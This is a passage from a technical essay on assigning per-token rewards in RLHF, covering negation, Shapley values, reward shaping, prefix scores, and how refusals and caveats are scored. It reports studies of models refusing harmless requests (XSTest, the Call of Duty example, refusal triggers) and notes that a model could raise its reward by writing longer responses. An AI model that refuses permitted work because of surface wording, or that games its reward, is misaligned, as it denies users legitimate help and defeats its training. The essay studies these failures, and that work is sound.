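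In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure, and they are right if the score is meant to explain how the phrase gets its meaning. But if a developer wants to know whether "favorite" was a good word to write after "used to be my", a negative score could be reasonable.

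A network can also learn the wrong interactions. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two networks on the sentence "This movie was not bad". DistilBERT, pretrained on a large amount of general text, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence. It had learned a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", even though "bad" was negative by itself. A simpler network trained from scratch classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. It mostly combined words in unhelpful pairs, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad", which both had negative interactions. So a reward model that takes context into account can still get negation wrong, and dividing its score among the tokens would carry the error into their rewards.

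Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, traced a negation interaction to the weights of a small language model trained on children's stories, whose layers multiply pairs of inputs. They used separate networks, trained on the model's internal activity, to identify the signals it combines. In one layer, a signal for negative sentiment and a signal for negation had almost no effect separately, but together they made positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. A two-component simplification of the calculation had a correlation of 0.76 with the real output when that output was active. They chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such mechanisms are, but it does show that the interaction can be part of a model's calculation and not just an artifact of how people divide up the score.

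Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about larger language models. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute separately to the answer "Italy". "Not" can apply to any idea, so by itself it doesn't indicate which answer is right.

### Whether any division is correct

Shapley values have the strongest claim to fairness. Dhamdhere and colleagues list four requirements that only Shapley values meet. The shares must add up to the total score, members that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a member that never changes the score must get nothing. If two scores are added, each member's share of the combined score must equal the sum of its shares of the two.

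The requirement of equal treatment splits the −1.6 equally between "not" and "good". It ignores that "not" modifies "good" and that the model wrote "not" first. This symmetry works well when order doesn't affect the reward, as when *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a reward among several candidate answers. It suits sentences less well, because word order usually matters.

The division also depends on how the reward model scores fragments that nobody would submit as an answer. Suppose "not" alone scores −0.4 instead of 0, perhaps because the model penalizes incomplete text, while the other scores, including the score for "not good", stay the same. Prefix differences now give "not" −0.4 and "good" −0.2, and the Shapley values become −1.0 and +0.4.

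Opposite effects can also disappear when each word gets only one number. Janizek and colleagues describe two inputs that each raise a score alone but cancel out together. Integrated gradients gives both inputs zero, as it would if neither were present. Their Shapley values are also zero, because each input adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second. A zero can therefore mean that a word did nothing, or that another word cancelled its large effect.

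In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how much information is lost by ignoring interactions between parts of an input. They hid random parts and tried to predict the model's output from what remained. Across four datasets, including long film reviews and questions about text, predictions that allowed for interactions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those that only added up each part's separate effect. They also cite an earlier finding that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can do worse on this test than always guessing the average output.

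In the worked example, adding up the Shapley values predicts 0 for the empty text, −0.8 for "not", +0.2 for "good" and −0.6 for "not good". The first and last predictions are exact, but the predictions for the single words are each off by 0.8. The Shapley values explain only 3% of the variation among the four scores, so although they add up to the right total for the full phrase, they are a poor guide to what would happen if the phrase were different.

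Measures that give word pairs their own shares can also disagree. For two words, the main interaction measures agree on −1.6, but in longer texts they differ in how they divide effects that need three or more words, such as "not", "very" and "good". *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several measures on a negative film review, in which the interaction between "headache" and "instead" was 0.252, 0.268 or 0.333, depending on the measure.

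Each rule can therefore be correct, since each measures something different. Deletion measures how the score changes when a word is blanked out and everything else is kept, and prefix differences measure how the score changes when the word appears. Neither measurement necessarily shows what a language model should have written.

### What a learner needs

A learner needs credit in Zhang's sense, which measures whether a different token at this point, given what came before, would have led to a better response. This depends on what the model would probably write next.

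Suppose a developer rewards positive film reviews, and the model has written "The film was". Its reviews that begin this way score +0.5 on average. This time it writes "not good", which ends the review with a score of −0.6. It could also have written "bad" after "not", which would have scored +0.3. For simplicity, assume these are the only two possible endings after "not".

If the model follows "not" with "good" 80% of the time, its average score after "not" is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.42. Choosing "not" lowered the expected score by 0.92, from +0.5 to −0.42. Choosing "good" lowered it by a further 0.18. The table also includes a model that usually writes "not bad", with the same starting average.

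| Chance of "good" after "not" | Average score after "not" | Credit for "not" | Credit for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.42 | −0.92 | −0.18 |
| 20% | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.72 |

In the first case, "not" gets most of the blame because it usually leads to a bad review. In the second, "not" usually leads to mild praise, so "good" was the bigger mistake. The phrase and its score are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the scores of "not", "good" and "not good" could give both answers. The right credit can also change during training, along with what the model tends to write after "not".

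Wu and colleagues describe two methods that come closer to this kind of credit. T-SPMO takes the sampled responses that share the text before a token and compares their average reward with the average for those that continue with that token. TVM trains a model to predict, at each token, the chance of reaching a correct final answer. Both learn from whether final answers are correct, which is easier to check than whether a caveat was appropriate.

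*SCAR* also acknowledges that using blanks is a compromise. Ideally, it would fill the missing parts of a response with text sampled from the language model and average the resulting rewards. Even then, some combinations would keep later words fixed while changing earlier ones, which a model that writes from left to right cannot do.

Prefix differences have the right form. If the prefix scores were +0.5 after "The film was" and −0.42 after "not", subtracting each score from the next would give the credits in the table's first row. However, the prefix scores can be unreliable, because a reward model trained on finished responses may score "The film was not" as a poor piece of writing instead of predicting how the review will probably turn out. The effect of such an error depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

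## When a wrong token score changes what is learned

A wrong token reward doesn't necessarily teach a model the wrong thing, because many algorithms train each token on the return, which is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the response. Under some conditions, mistakes in early rewards cancel out of this sum.

### How early mistakes cancel

Suppose a developer again rewards positive film reviews. A model begins with "The cast is superb", which earns +1, and 50 tokens later it writes "I was asleep within twenty minutes", which earns −1.5. For simplicity, assume that each passage's reward falls on one token and that every other token gets zero. The review's total reward and the opening's return are both 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training makes the opening less likely, just as a response-level reward would.

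With prefix differences, the rule behind RED, the return for token t is always

return_t = R(full response) − R(text before token t).

The prefix score just after token t cancels out of the return, so it doesn't matter if that score was far too high. The score before token t remains, but it is the same whichever token the model writes next. For example, the prefix score is +1 after the superb opening, and the finished review might score −0.5 or +0.3. The returns are then −1.5 and −0.7, which differ by 0.8, just as the final scores do. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, lowering every option's return by the same amount leaves the average update unchanged.

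This is one case of a general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number called a potential to every situation a learner can be in. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the prefix score can serve as the potential. The extra reward for moving from one situation to the next is

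F = γ · Φ(after) − Φ(before).

Here Φ is the potential and γ is the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the difference between the two potentials. In text generation, every finished response must have the same potential, usually zero, so that no extra reward is left over at the end.

Ng and colleagues prove that adding F never changes which behaviour is best, however poor the potentials are, and that any other kind of extra reward can change it unless more is known about the task. They trace several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to extra rewards that were not derived from potentials. In *TLCR*, responses grew longer when negative token rewards were removed, which is a similar bug.

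Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives extra rewards computed from potentials makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with those potentials as its first guesses of each situation's worth. A wrong prefix score used as a potential is then like a wrong first guess, which slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. The proof covers algorithms that store an estimated value for each action. PPO and GRPO don't work this way, so for language models the result is an analogy.

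### Rewards that add up but still mislead

Token rewards must add up to the response's score, and each must depend only on the text so far. Shapley values don't meet the second condition. The table gives the Shapley values for "not good" and "not bad", using the same invented scores as before.

| Response | Score | Reward for "not" | Reward for the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
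| not bad | +0.3 | +0.65 | −0.35 |

Nothing follows the second word, so its return is its own reward. After "not", training would therefore favour "good" (+0.2) over "bad" (−0.35), even though "not bad" is the better review by 0.9 points. The total is right in both rows, but most of the difference between the two reviews is assigned to "not", which the model had already written when it chose between "good" and "bad". Prefix differences give "good" −0.6 and "bad" +0.3, so training would favour "bad", the correct choice.

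Attention shares also come from the finished response, so they lack the same guarantee. One fix is to train every token on the total reward instead of on the rewards that follow it, but this brings back the response-level reward.

### Discounts and short-sighted forecasts

Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. In the film review, the penalty for falling asleep comes after the praise for the cast, so discounting weakens its effect on that praise.

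| What the training algorithm uses for the opening | Signal |
|---|---|
| All later rewards, no discount | −0.5 |
| All later rewards, discount of 0.99 per token | +0.09 |
| All later rewards, discount of 0.95 per token | +0.88 |
| The opening's own reward alone | +1 |

With a discount of 0.95, the penalty of −1.5 shrinks to about −0.12 over 50 tokens. It outweighs the opening only if it comes within seven tokens, and many reversals take longer than that. Even with a discount of 0.99, the opening still gets the wrong sign over 50 tokens.

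The formula from Ng and colleagues avoids the problem by including the discount in the extra reward. While the prefix score stays at 1, each token gets 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05, and these small penalties gradually offset the early reward. The opening's return is then about −0.04, which is small but has the right sign. A system that discounts its returns but rewards plain differences between prefix scores lacks these offsetting penalties.

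Few systems for training chatbots discount this way. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses a discount of about 1. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) give each sentence a reward, and they also add up later rewards without a discount.

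But PPO can produce the same effect in another way. It usually trains a value model to predict the rewards still to come, and it computes a token's advantage partly from these predictions and partly from the rewards that actually follow. A setting called λ controls the mixture. The actual rewards count in full at λ = 1, but at lower values a prediction error k tokens later counts only λ^k as much. Chen and colleagues list a λ of 0.95, a common choice.

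Suppose the discount is 1, λ is 0.95, and the value model predicted zero before the review began. If it keeps predicting zero until the reviewer falls asleep, the opening's advantage is +0.88, the same as with a discount of 0.95. If it predicts half of the coming penalty as soon as the opening appears, the advantage is about +0.19. The opening gets −0.5 only if the value model predicts the whole penalty at that point. A value model can learn that superb openings often come before complaints if the language model writes such reviews often enough, but it is unlikely to learn to predict a rare reversal.

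Training can also use a token's own reward alone, at least in part. P2T adds each token's reward to the advantage of the whole response, and later steps don't change the amount added. If an opening step scored +1 in a response with an advantage of −0.5, its tokens would end up with at least +0.5.

Using only a token's own reward is safe when that reward measures the change in an accurate forecast. The method of Manvi and colleagues, for example, estimates the chance of success at each token. If superb openings usually led to bad reviews, an accurate forecast would fall as soon as the opening appeared, so later rewards would have no mistake to cancel.

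### Clipping and rescaling

PPO also limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With the limit of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues use, the training objective does not reward raising or lowering the probability by more than 10% before the model writes new responses. This clipping never changes the sign of a token's advantage, but it can reverse the combined effect of several updates when that effect depends on the sizes of their advantages. Suppose similar openings have an advantage of +1 in nine reviews and −12 in a tenth. The average is −0.3, so the openings should become less likely. In the extreme case where every update reaches the limit, nine increases of 10% outweigh one decrease of 10%, and the openings become more likely.

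Rescaling the rewards can cause a similar problem. Yin and colleagues, who reward short segments of text, subtract the average reward for each segment's position in the response and divide by the usual spread at that position. If the averages are zero and the spread is 0.5 near the start and 1.5 near the end, the film review's +1 becomes +2 and its −1.5 becomes −1, which changes the opening's return from −0.5 to +1.

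Rescaling by position worked better in practice, giving the model a length-adjusted win rate of 31.05% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.64% without rescaling and 17.34% when all positions shared one average and spread. The cancellation argument therefore describes an ideal that developers may give up when another method trains better.

### Can a reward model score half a response?

The cancellation argument allows prefix scores to be wrong, but their accuracy matters when anything weakens the cancellation. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that ordinary training doesn't guarantee any accuracy in these scores. Training compares only finished responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model that gave 0 to every prefix and the right score to every full response would fit the data perfectly.

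The theorem describes what the data guarantee. Real reward models are less arbitrary than that because they use the same parameters at every position. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) measured how existing reward models score the openings of paired responses about helpfulness and harmlessness. The models gave the eventual winner's opening the higher score 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a response's first few words often reveal little about its quality.

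The researchers also asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for human judges, which of two openings was better. The reward models agreed with these judgments more than 65% of the time at every length, but the judgments matched the eventual winner less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens. Reward models thus seem to score an opening more by how it reads so far than by how the response will end, and scoring this way would give "The cast is superb" its +1.

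Qiu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to score each sentence by the change in prefix score, and trained a language model on the undiscounted sum of these changes. Their own method, which uses a reward model trained to score sentences, beat this version in 76.5% of comparisons. It beat the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning, in 79.1%, but a model trained with ordinary response-level rewards in only 58.5%. Training on differences between unreliable prefix scores therefore seems to have achieved very little. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the errors the reward model makes when it scores incomplete text.

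In theory, those errors cancel only on average over many continuations of the same opening, and training usually includes just a few. If prefix scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the final result, they add noise that can obscure the useful signal. Li and colleagues got good results in question answering by applying the same subtraction at each token, so the damage probably depends on the reward model and the task.

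Yin and colleagues ran a harsher version, in which an ordinary reward model scored each segment directly. The length-adjusted win rate fell to 14.39%, below both the starting model's 18.89% and the 27.05% achieved with response-level rewards. Responses also shrank to less than half their original length. The paper does not describe subtracting earlier scores, so the segment rewards would not necessarily add up to the score of the response.

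### Three repairs, and the reversal that hasn't happened yet

Researchers have proposed several ways to make prefix scores more meaningful. They tested the three below mainly in guided decoding, where a reward model helps choose each token and the language model stays unchanged. Good prefix scores matter even more there than in training, because each token becomes final before any later text exists.

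Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on partial responses. They cut both responses in each comparison to the same length and label the winner's opening "better". With unlimited data, the difference between two openings' scores then gives the probability that a response with one opening beats a response with the other.

A later reversal affects such a score only through averages. If most responses that open with praise for the cast win, that opening gets a high score, even in the review that ends with the reviewer falling asleep. The averages come from the responses in the dataset, which may reverse themselves more or less often than those of the model being trained.

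A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticized averages of this kind and proposed scoring a prefix by its best possible continuation:

V(text so far) = the highest V(text so far + next token) over all possible next tokens.

In the paper's example, one opening leads half the time to a response worth 6 and half the time to one worth −6, while another always leads to a response worth 4. The openings average 0 and 4, so scoring by average favours the second, even though only the first can lead to the best response, which is worth 6.

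Scoring a token by its best continuation makes sense if the system will search for that continuation. When used to assign credit, this method can give far too much, because it assumes that every helpful reversal will happen. After "17 times 6 is 112", the model can always write "No, that's wrong. It is 102" and get full marks from a final-answer checker. The score is therefore as high after the error as before it, and "112" goes unpenalized even if the model almost never corrects itself. Rashid and colleagues object to averaging over the language model's own continuations because the result depends on the model that training is supposed to improve. But credit in Zhang's sense depends on that model too, since a mistake matters more when the model is unlikely to fix it.

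Xie and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, which they call score consistency. If one full response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must also score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Reversals make this hard to satisfy. Suppose two reviews open with the same praise for the cast, but one ends favorably and the other unfavorably, and a third review with a different opening scores between them. The praise must score at least as high as the third review's opening because the favorable review scores higher than the third. It must also score no higher than that opening because the unfavorable review scores lower. The two openings must have equal scores, so the reward model cannot rank them.

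In practice, the researchers only train the reward model towards consistency. They cut response pairs at random points and remove any pair in which a second reward model scores the losing response's opening higher. They also give more weight to pairs where that model's scores clearly differ. Their method improved GPT-4's ratings of guided decoding by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summaries and reasoning. But the filter probably removes many of the pairs that would teach the reward model about reversals. If a response starts badly and recovers to win, its opening is likely to score lower than the loser's, so the filter removes the pair.

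None of the three repairs can predict whether a given opening will be reversed. At best, a prefix score reflects how often similar openings are reversed, and rewards for the later text must supply the rest of the correction.

### Scoring segments and sentences

Another option is to score larger units, because a unit that contains both "not" and "good" can have a single score. Yin and colleagues use the language model's uncertainty to divide text into segments. A token starts a new segment if many other tokens were plausible in its place, and joins the current segment if it was easy to predict. At the settings that worked best, segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens.

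This rule may separate a negation from the word it negates. After "The film was not", the next word could be almost anything, so "good" may well start a new segment. The damage is limited, because the reward model's input for each segment includes all the text before it. If "not" and "good" share a segment, the method divides its reward equally among the tokens, so a score of −0.6 for "not good" becomes −0.3 for each word.

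| Construction | Learned segments | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | Together or apart, depending on how predictable "good" is | Together |
| "may be good" | Together or apart, for the same reason | Together |
| "The plot is thin, but the film is a joy" | Probably apart | Together, unless a comma ends the unit |
| "The cast is superb. … I was asleep within twenty minutes." | Apart | Apart |

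The table's entries follow from the cutting rules, and nobody seems to have counted how often each case occurs. The comma matters because Yin and colleagues also tested "sentences" that ended at commas, colons and semicolons as well as full stops, which separates most clauses with "but" from the clauses they overturn. With the main 3.8-billion-parameter model, these "sentences" had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.56%, compared with 27.05% for whole responses, 27.82% for tokens and 31.05% for learned segments. Learned segments also beat tokens with two other models, by 3.7 and 1.3 points.

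Their reward model also has a weakness, because it is trained to make the average of the segment scores match people's preferences, while reinforcement learning maximizes the sum. Five segments worth 0.2 each have a lower average than two worth 0.4 each but a higher sum, so without rescaling, the language model could increase its reward by writing more. The rescaling is partly meant to limit this.

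Qiu and colleagues use a trained program to find sentence boundaries, so "The plot is thin, but the film is a joy" is usually kept as one sentence. A sentence's reward is the change in prefix score from its start to its end, multiplied by a learned weight, and these weighted changes add up to the score of the response. In one example, a student asks for advice about dropping out of college. The sentence model rewards two practical suggestions and penalizes a third sentence that is only a complaint, while an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one fairly high score.

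A reversal in a later sentence is outside the unit, but it still affects the opening through the undiscounted sum. This is close to the ideal case for cancellation, except that the weights depend on the finished response, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to later sentences.

Chen and colleagues combine sentences and tokens. Their system, S2T-RLHF, deletes words from each sentence to see how the response's score changes, and uses the results to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In training, these shares become weights on the advantage A of the whole response:

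A_t = A · [(1 − m) + m · clip(w_t / average w)],

where w_t is the token's share, m sets how much the shares matter, and the clipping keeps extreme weights in bounds. For example, take m = 0.5 and A = −0.5. A token with twice the average share gets −0.75, and one with 0.4 times the average gets −0.35. As with attention shares and DATC, every token's signal has the same sign as A, so a superb opening in a bad review can't get a positive signal by mistake.

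One reason Chen and colleagues give for weighting tokens differently is that an error in a negation can drastically alter a sentence's meaning. However, the test of a sentence's influence normally deletes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It leaves "but" in place, and probably "not" as well, since part-of-speech taggers usually label "not" as a particle. The test can therefore miss the word that determines what a sentence contributes.

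They also argue that dividing a noisy score too finely magnifies the noise. They illustrate this with a single example at a high learning rate, in which the training reward turned negative and stayed there for much of the run under attention shares and *SCAR*, but not under S2T-RLHF. In broader comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini chose S2T-RLHF over ordinary response-level training in 58.1% of cases and the reverse in 28.4%. Against *SCAR*, the margin was smaller, at 45.6% to 35.3%.

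### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with per-token rewards and then measured its negated, hedged and reversed statements separately. The worked examples show that a wrong score can change what a model learns, but not how often this happens.

The nearest evidence is about the accuracy of reward models. Qiu and colleagues trained three reward models on the same data. One scored whole responses, one scored sentences, and one added up a score for every token. They compared the models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

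| Type of question | Whole response | Sentences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 61.0% | 61.8% | 55.7% |
| Safety | 77.0% | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| Reasoning | 81.8% | 88.9% | 84.4% |

The token model beat the whole-response model on ordinary chat and reasoning, but it was more than five points worse on hard chat and safety. In many of the safety questions, the better response is a refusal. One would expect this pattern if adding up token scores handled refusals and subtle differences badly. But both categories mix many kinds of text, so the gap could have other causes.

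## Refusals: declining a request while naming the harm

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divide a typical refusal into the refusal statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and the reason that follows it. The statement contains the negator, and the reason often names the harm. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) lists the ten tokens most typical of refusals in each of two language models. Both lists include "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and the "'t" of "can't". One list also includes "illegal" and "dangerous", and the other includes "harmful".

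A reward model that scores single words could misjudge either the refusal or the mention of harm. If it gives "bomb" and "kill" −1 each and every other word zero, "I can't help you build a bomb; it could kill people" gets −2 and "I can't help with that" gets 0, so training favours the vaguer refusal. If it instead learned from safety data in which good replies open with "can't", and gives that word +1, "I can't help with that" earns +1 whether the user asked for a bomb or a cake recipe, so training makes refusals more common even when the request is harmless.

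### Every token as a one-word answer

Christian and colleagues used ten reward models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

In one 2-billion-parameter reward model, "love" scored about 4.3 and the average token about −5.3. Slurs and words for violence made up much of the bottom of the ranking, with "murderers" at −9.5, but "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost the same as "killers". In a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers affected the first model more strongly, while training for helpful answers had more effect on the second. The penalty for naming harm may therefore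 vary a lot between reward models.

When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead, negative words scored higher than positive ones. A search for high-scoring short answers found "regret" and "despair". The same word could score differently depending on the question, so the models were not applying a fixed list of word scores.

The reversal was incomplete. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers to each. "Impossible", which Christian and colleagues class as a refusal, scored well on both. This could be because refusals are rewarded regardless of the question, or because refusing is a reasonable response to these two questions, since neither has a correct answer.

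These scores don't show how the word "kill" affects a refusal's score. The one-word answer "Murderers" isn't a refusal and has no "can't" before it, and reward models learn from full responses, which are rarely a single word. A more direct test would score the same refusal twice, once with the harm named and once with "that" in its place.

### Mentioning harm and doing harm

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*). A refusal that names bomb-making is closer to a mention, because it refers to the act without helping anyone do it.

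Researchers tested language models on counterspeech, replies that oppose hateful or false posts and often repeat part of them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to detect hate or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of the replies, respectively. Confusing use with mention seems to have contributed to these errors. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had confused the two, but only 4.5% of the others.

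Older hate-speech classifiers had similar trouble. *HateCheck* (2020) found that they reacted too strongly to particular words and did poorly on negated hate and counterspeech. Its tests include 133 sentences like "No [group] deserves to die" and 173 that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, according to *Checking HateCheck* (2022).

Later systems still have this problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on the names of groups to predict hate. They flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, and they missed hate that contained no telltale words. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* reported that none of the systems it tested, including four general-purpose language models, reliably matched community members' judgments about when a slur was reclaimed.

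These systems are all classifiers, not reward models. Refusals should also be easier to recognize than counterspeech, which seldom opens with anything as clear as "I can't help you".

### When refusing becomes a habit

A model can also learn to refuse any request that looks bad. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Without its original system prompt, a set of standing instructions, it fully refused 14%, so those instructions caused many of the refusals. GPT-4 fully refused 6%.

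When asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, the Llama model replied that it could not advise on harming or killing anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". This refusal contains a negator and names the harm, but it is wrong because the request was harmless. Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to certain words.

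Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced refusals of harmless requests to training data. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to get the documents legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 4% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the harmless versions. With ordinary harmless examples added to the training, it still refused 71%.

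In a related experiment with about 22,000 ordinary examples, the model even refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Replacing those examples with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones cut this to 1%, but raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse in one test from 1.4% to 8.0%. The figures are approximate because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and they come from small experimental models, not commercial chatbots.

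*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for why models refuse requests that only look toxic. Training a model to refuse one request also changes its responses to requests it represents similarly. This spillover from toxic requests to toxic-looking ones stayed high throughout safety training.

Kim and Kim looked for the part of the refusal that causes the damage. They trained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals, varying only the form of the refusals. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that two of the models answered.

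| Form of the refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 49% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason in general terms | 66% | 69% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 83% |

Naming the harmful act gave the best results on harmless questions, although a scorer of single words would penalize the words used to name it. Models trained on reasons that named the act were slightly less safe, complying with 4% to 8% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 2% for models trained on a statement followed by a reason.

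An opening without a negator can also lead a model to refuse harmless questions. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the Llama model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. It answered 55% with fifteen varied refusal statements, which was more than with a single fixed one. Apparently, if responses to harmful requests always open the same way, a model can learn to produce that opening whenever it sees similar wording.

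In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only when a training request contained a chosen word. When the word was "money", the model answered 36% of harmless questions about money, down from 60%. But the share also fell to 42% when the word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot", so the refusals were not tied to one word.

These experiments used supervised training, which makes every token of an example more likely and involves no reward model. A method that rewarded the opening more than the rest would presumably strengthen the habit. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) puts extra weight on tokens such as "I cannot answer" because they determine what the whole reply does. For a harmful request, this agrees with Zhang's definition of credit, which assigns most of it to "can't". In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*,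 Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a similar weighting raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 40.7% to 44.0%, and they suggest that too much emphasis on such tokens may add to over-refusal.

Response-level rewards can be wrong in the same way. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an AI judge compared four responses to a harmless request in pairs. The best response earned 2.5 points, and a needless refusal came second with 2. The average was 1.5, so the refusal had a positive advantage and training would have made it more likely.

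*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this by using different rewards for harmful and harmless requests. For harmless requests, the reward formula takes a minimum, so a high safety score cannot make up for a low usefulness score. The method rewards whole responses and depends mainly on knowing whether the request is harmful.

### Preferring one refusal to another

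Preference training can also make a model refuse less. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this with DPO, which learns directly from response pairs. In their simplest experiment, the model answered yes-or-no questions with one token, and they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". In a 1-billion-parameter model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

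This can happen because DPO only requires the gap between the two responses to grow, and a gap can grow while both probabilities fall. Suppose each word has a single number for how negative it is, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The model represents the question by another number, and a word's score is the product of the two. Lowering the question's number by 1 changes the scores as follows:

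Never: −2
No: −1
Yes: +1

"No" has gained a point on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained two points on "No". Real models use thousands of numbers for each word, and training changes those numbers too, but the same principle applies. What "No" and "Never" have in common largely cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards "Yes".

The same thing happened with full refusals. Razin and colleagues trained two models solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses each model had written. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and the researchers used a general reward model to choose between them. After training, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

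To fix this, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the two responses in each pair and kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

DPO's training objective compares the probabilities of whole responses and uses no per-token reward. But the result matters for methods that take token rewards from a DPO-trained model's probability ratios. With β = 0.1, a fall in the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 gives it a reward of about −0.44, while "Yes" gets a positive reward. A system that reused these rewards would penalize "No", the answer people preferred.

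### How much the preceding text helps

In the bomb refusal, "can't" comes before the harmful words, and nothing later reverses it. A scorer can be trained to use that earlier "can't". *ForeSight* (2026) describes a system that predicts from the first part of a reply whether the whole reply will be harmful. Under its labelling instructions, refusals are safe, so a model trained on those labels should learn that "bomb" is harmless after "I can't help you build a".

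An early "can't" should keep token rewards from punishing a refusal for naming harm, provided that the scorer handles negation well. But not every refusal has one. One of Kim and Kim's examples begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", which names the act before condemning it and has no separate negator. Reasons of this kind gave the best results on harmless questions, but they lack the protection of an early "can't".

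The other danger is rewarding refusal for its own sake, and the preceding words of the response help much less with that. When a model scores the "can't" in "I can't", the only earlier word is "I", so whether refusing is right depends on the request. *ForeSight*'s labelling instructions leave the request out because the aim is to detect dangerous text. They give a refusal and a harmless answer the same label, which is reasonable for a safety monitor. But if a developer used that label as the only reward, a model would get the same reward for refusing to give a cake recipe as for providing one.

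## Caveats: stating doubt and limits

Whether a caveat is appropriate depends on the answer it accompanies, unlike a refusal, which can be judged mostly from the request. "I may be wrong" helps a reader when the answer is uncertain but wastes their time when it is well supported.

### When a caveat carries information

Some caveats express real doubt, such as "Probably the bristlecone pine, but I may be wrong." Others state an exception, such as "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults, but ask a doctor first if you take blood thinners." Both can change what the reader does next, whereas a filler caveat can't because the model would have added it to any answer.

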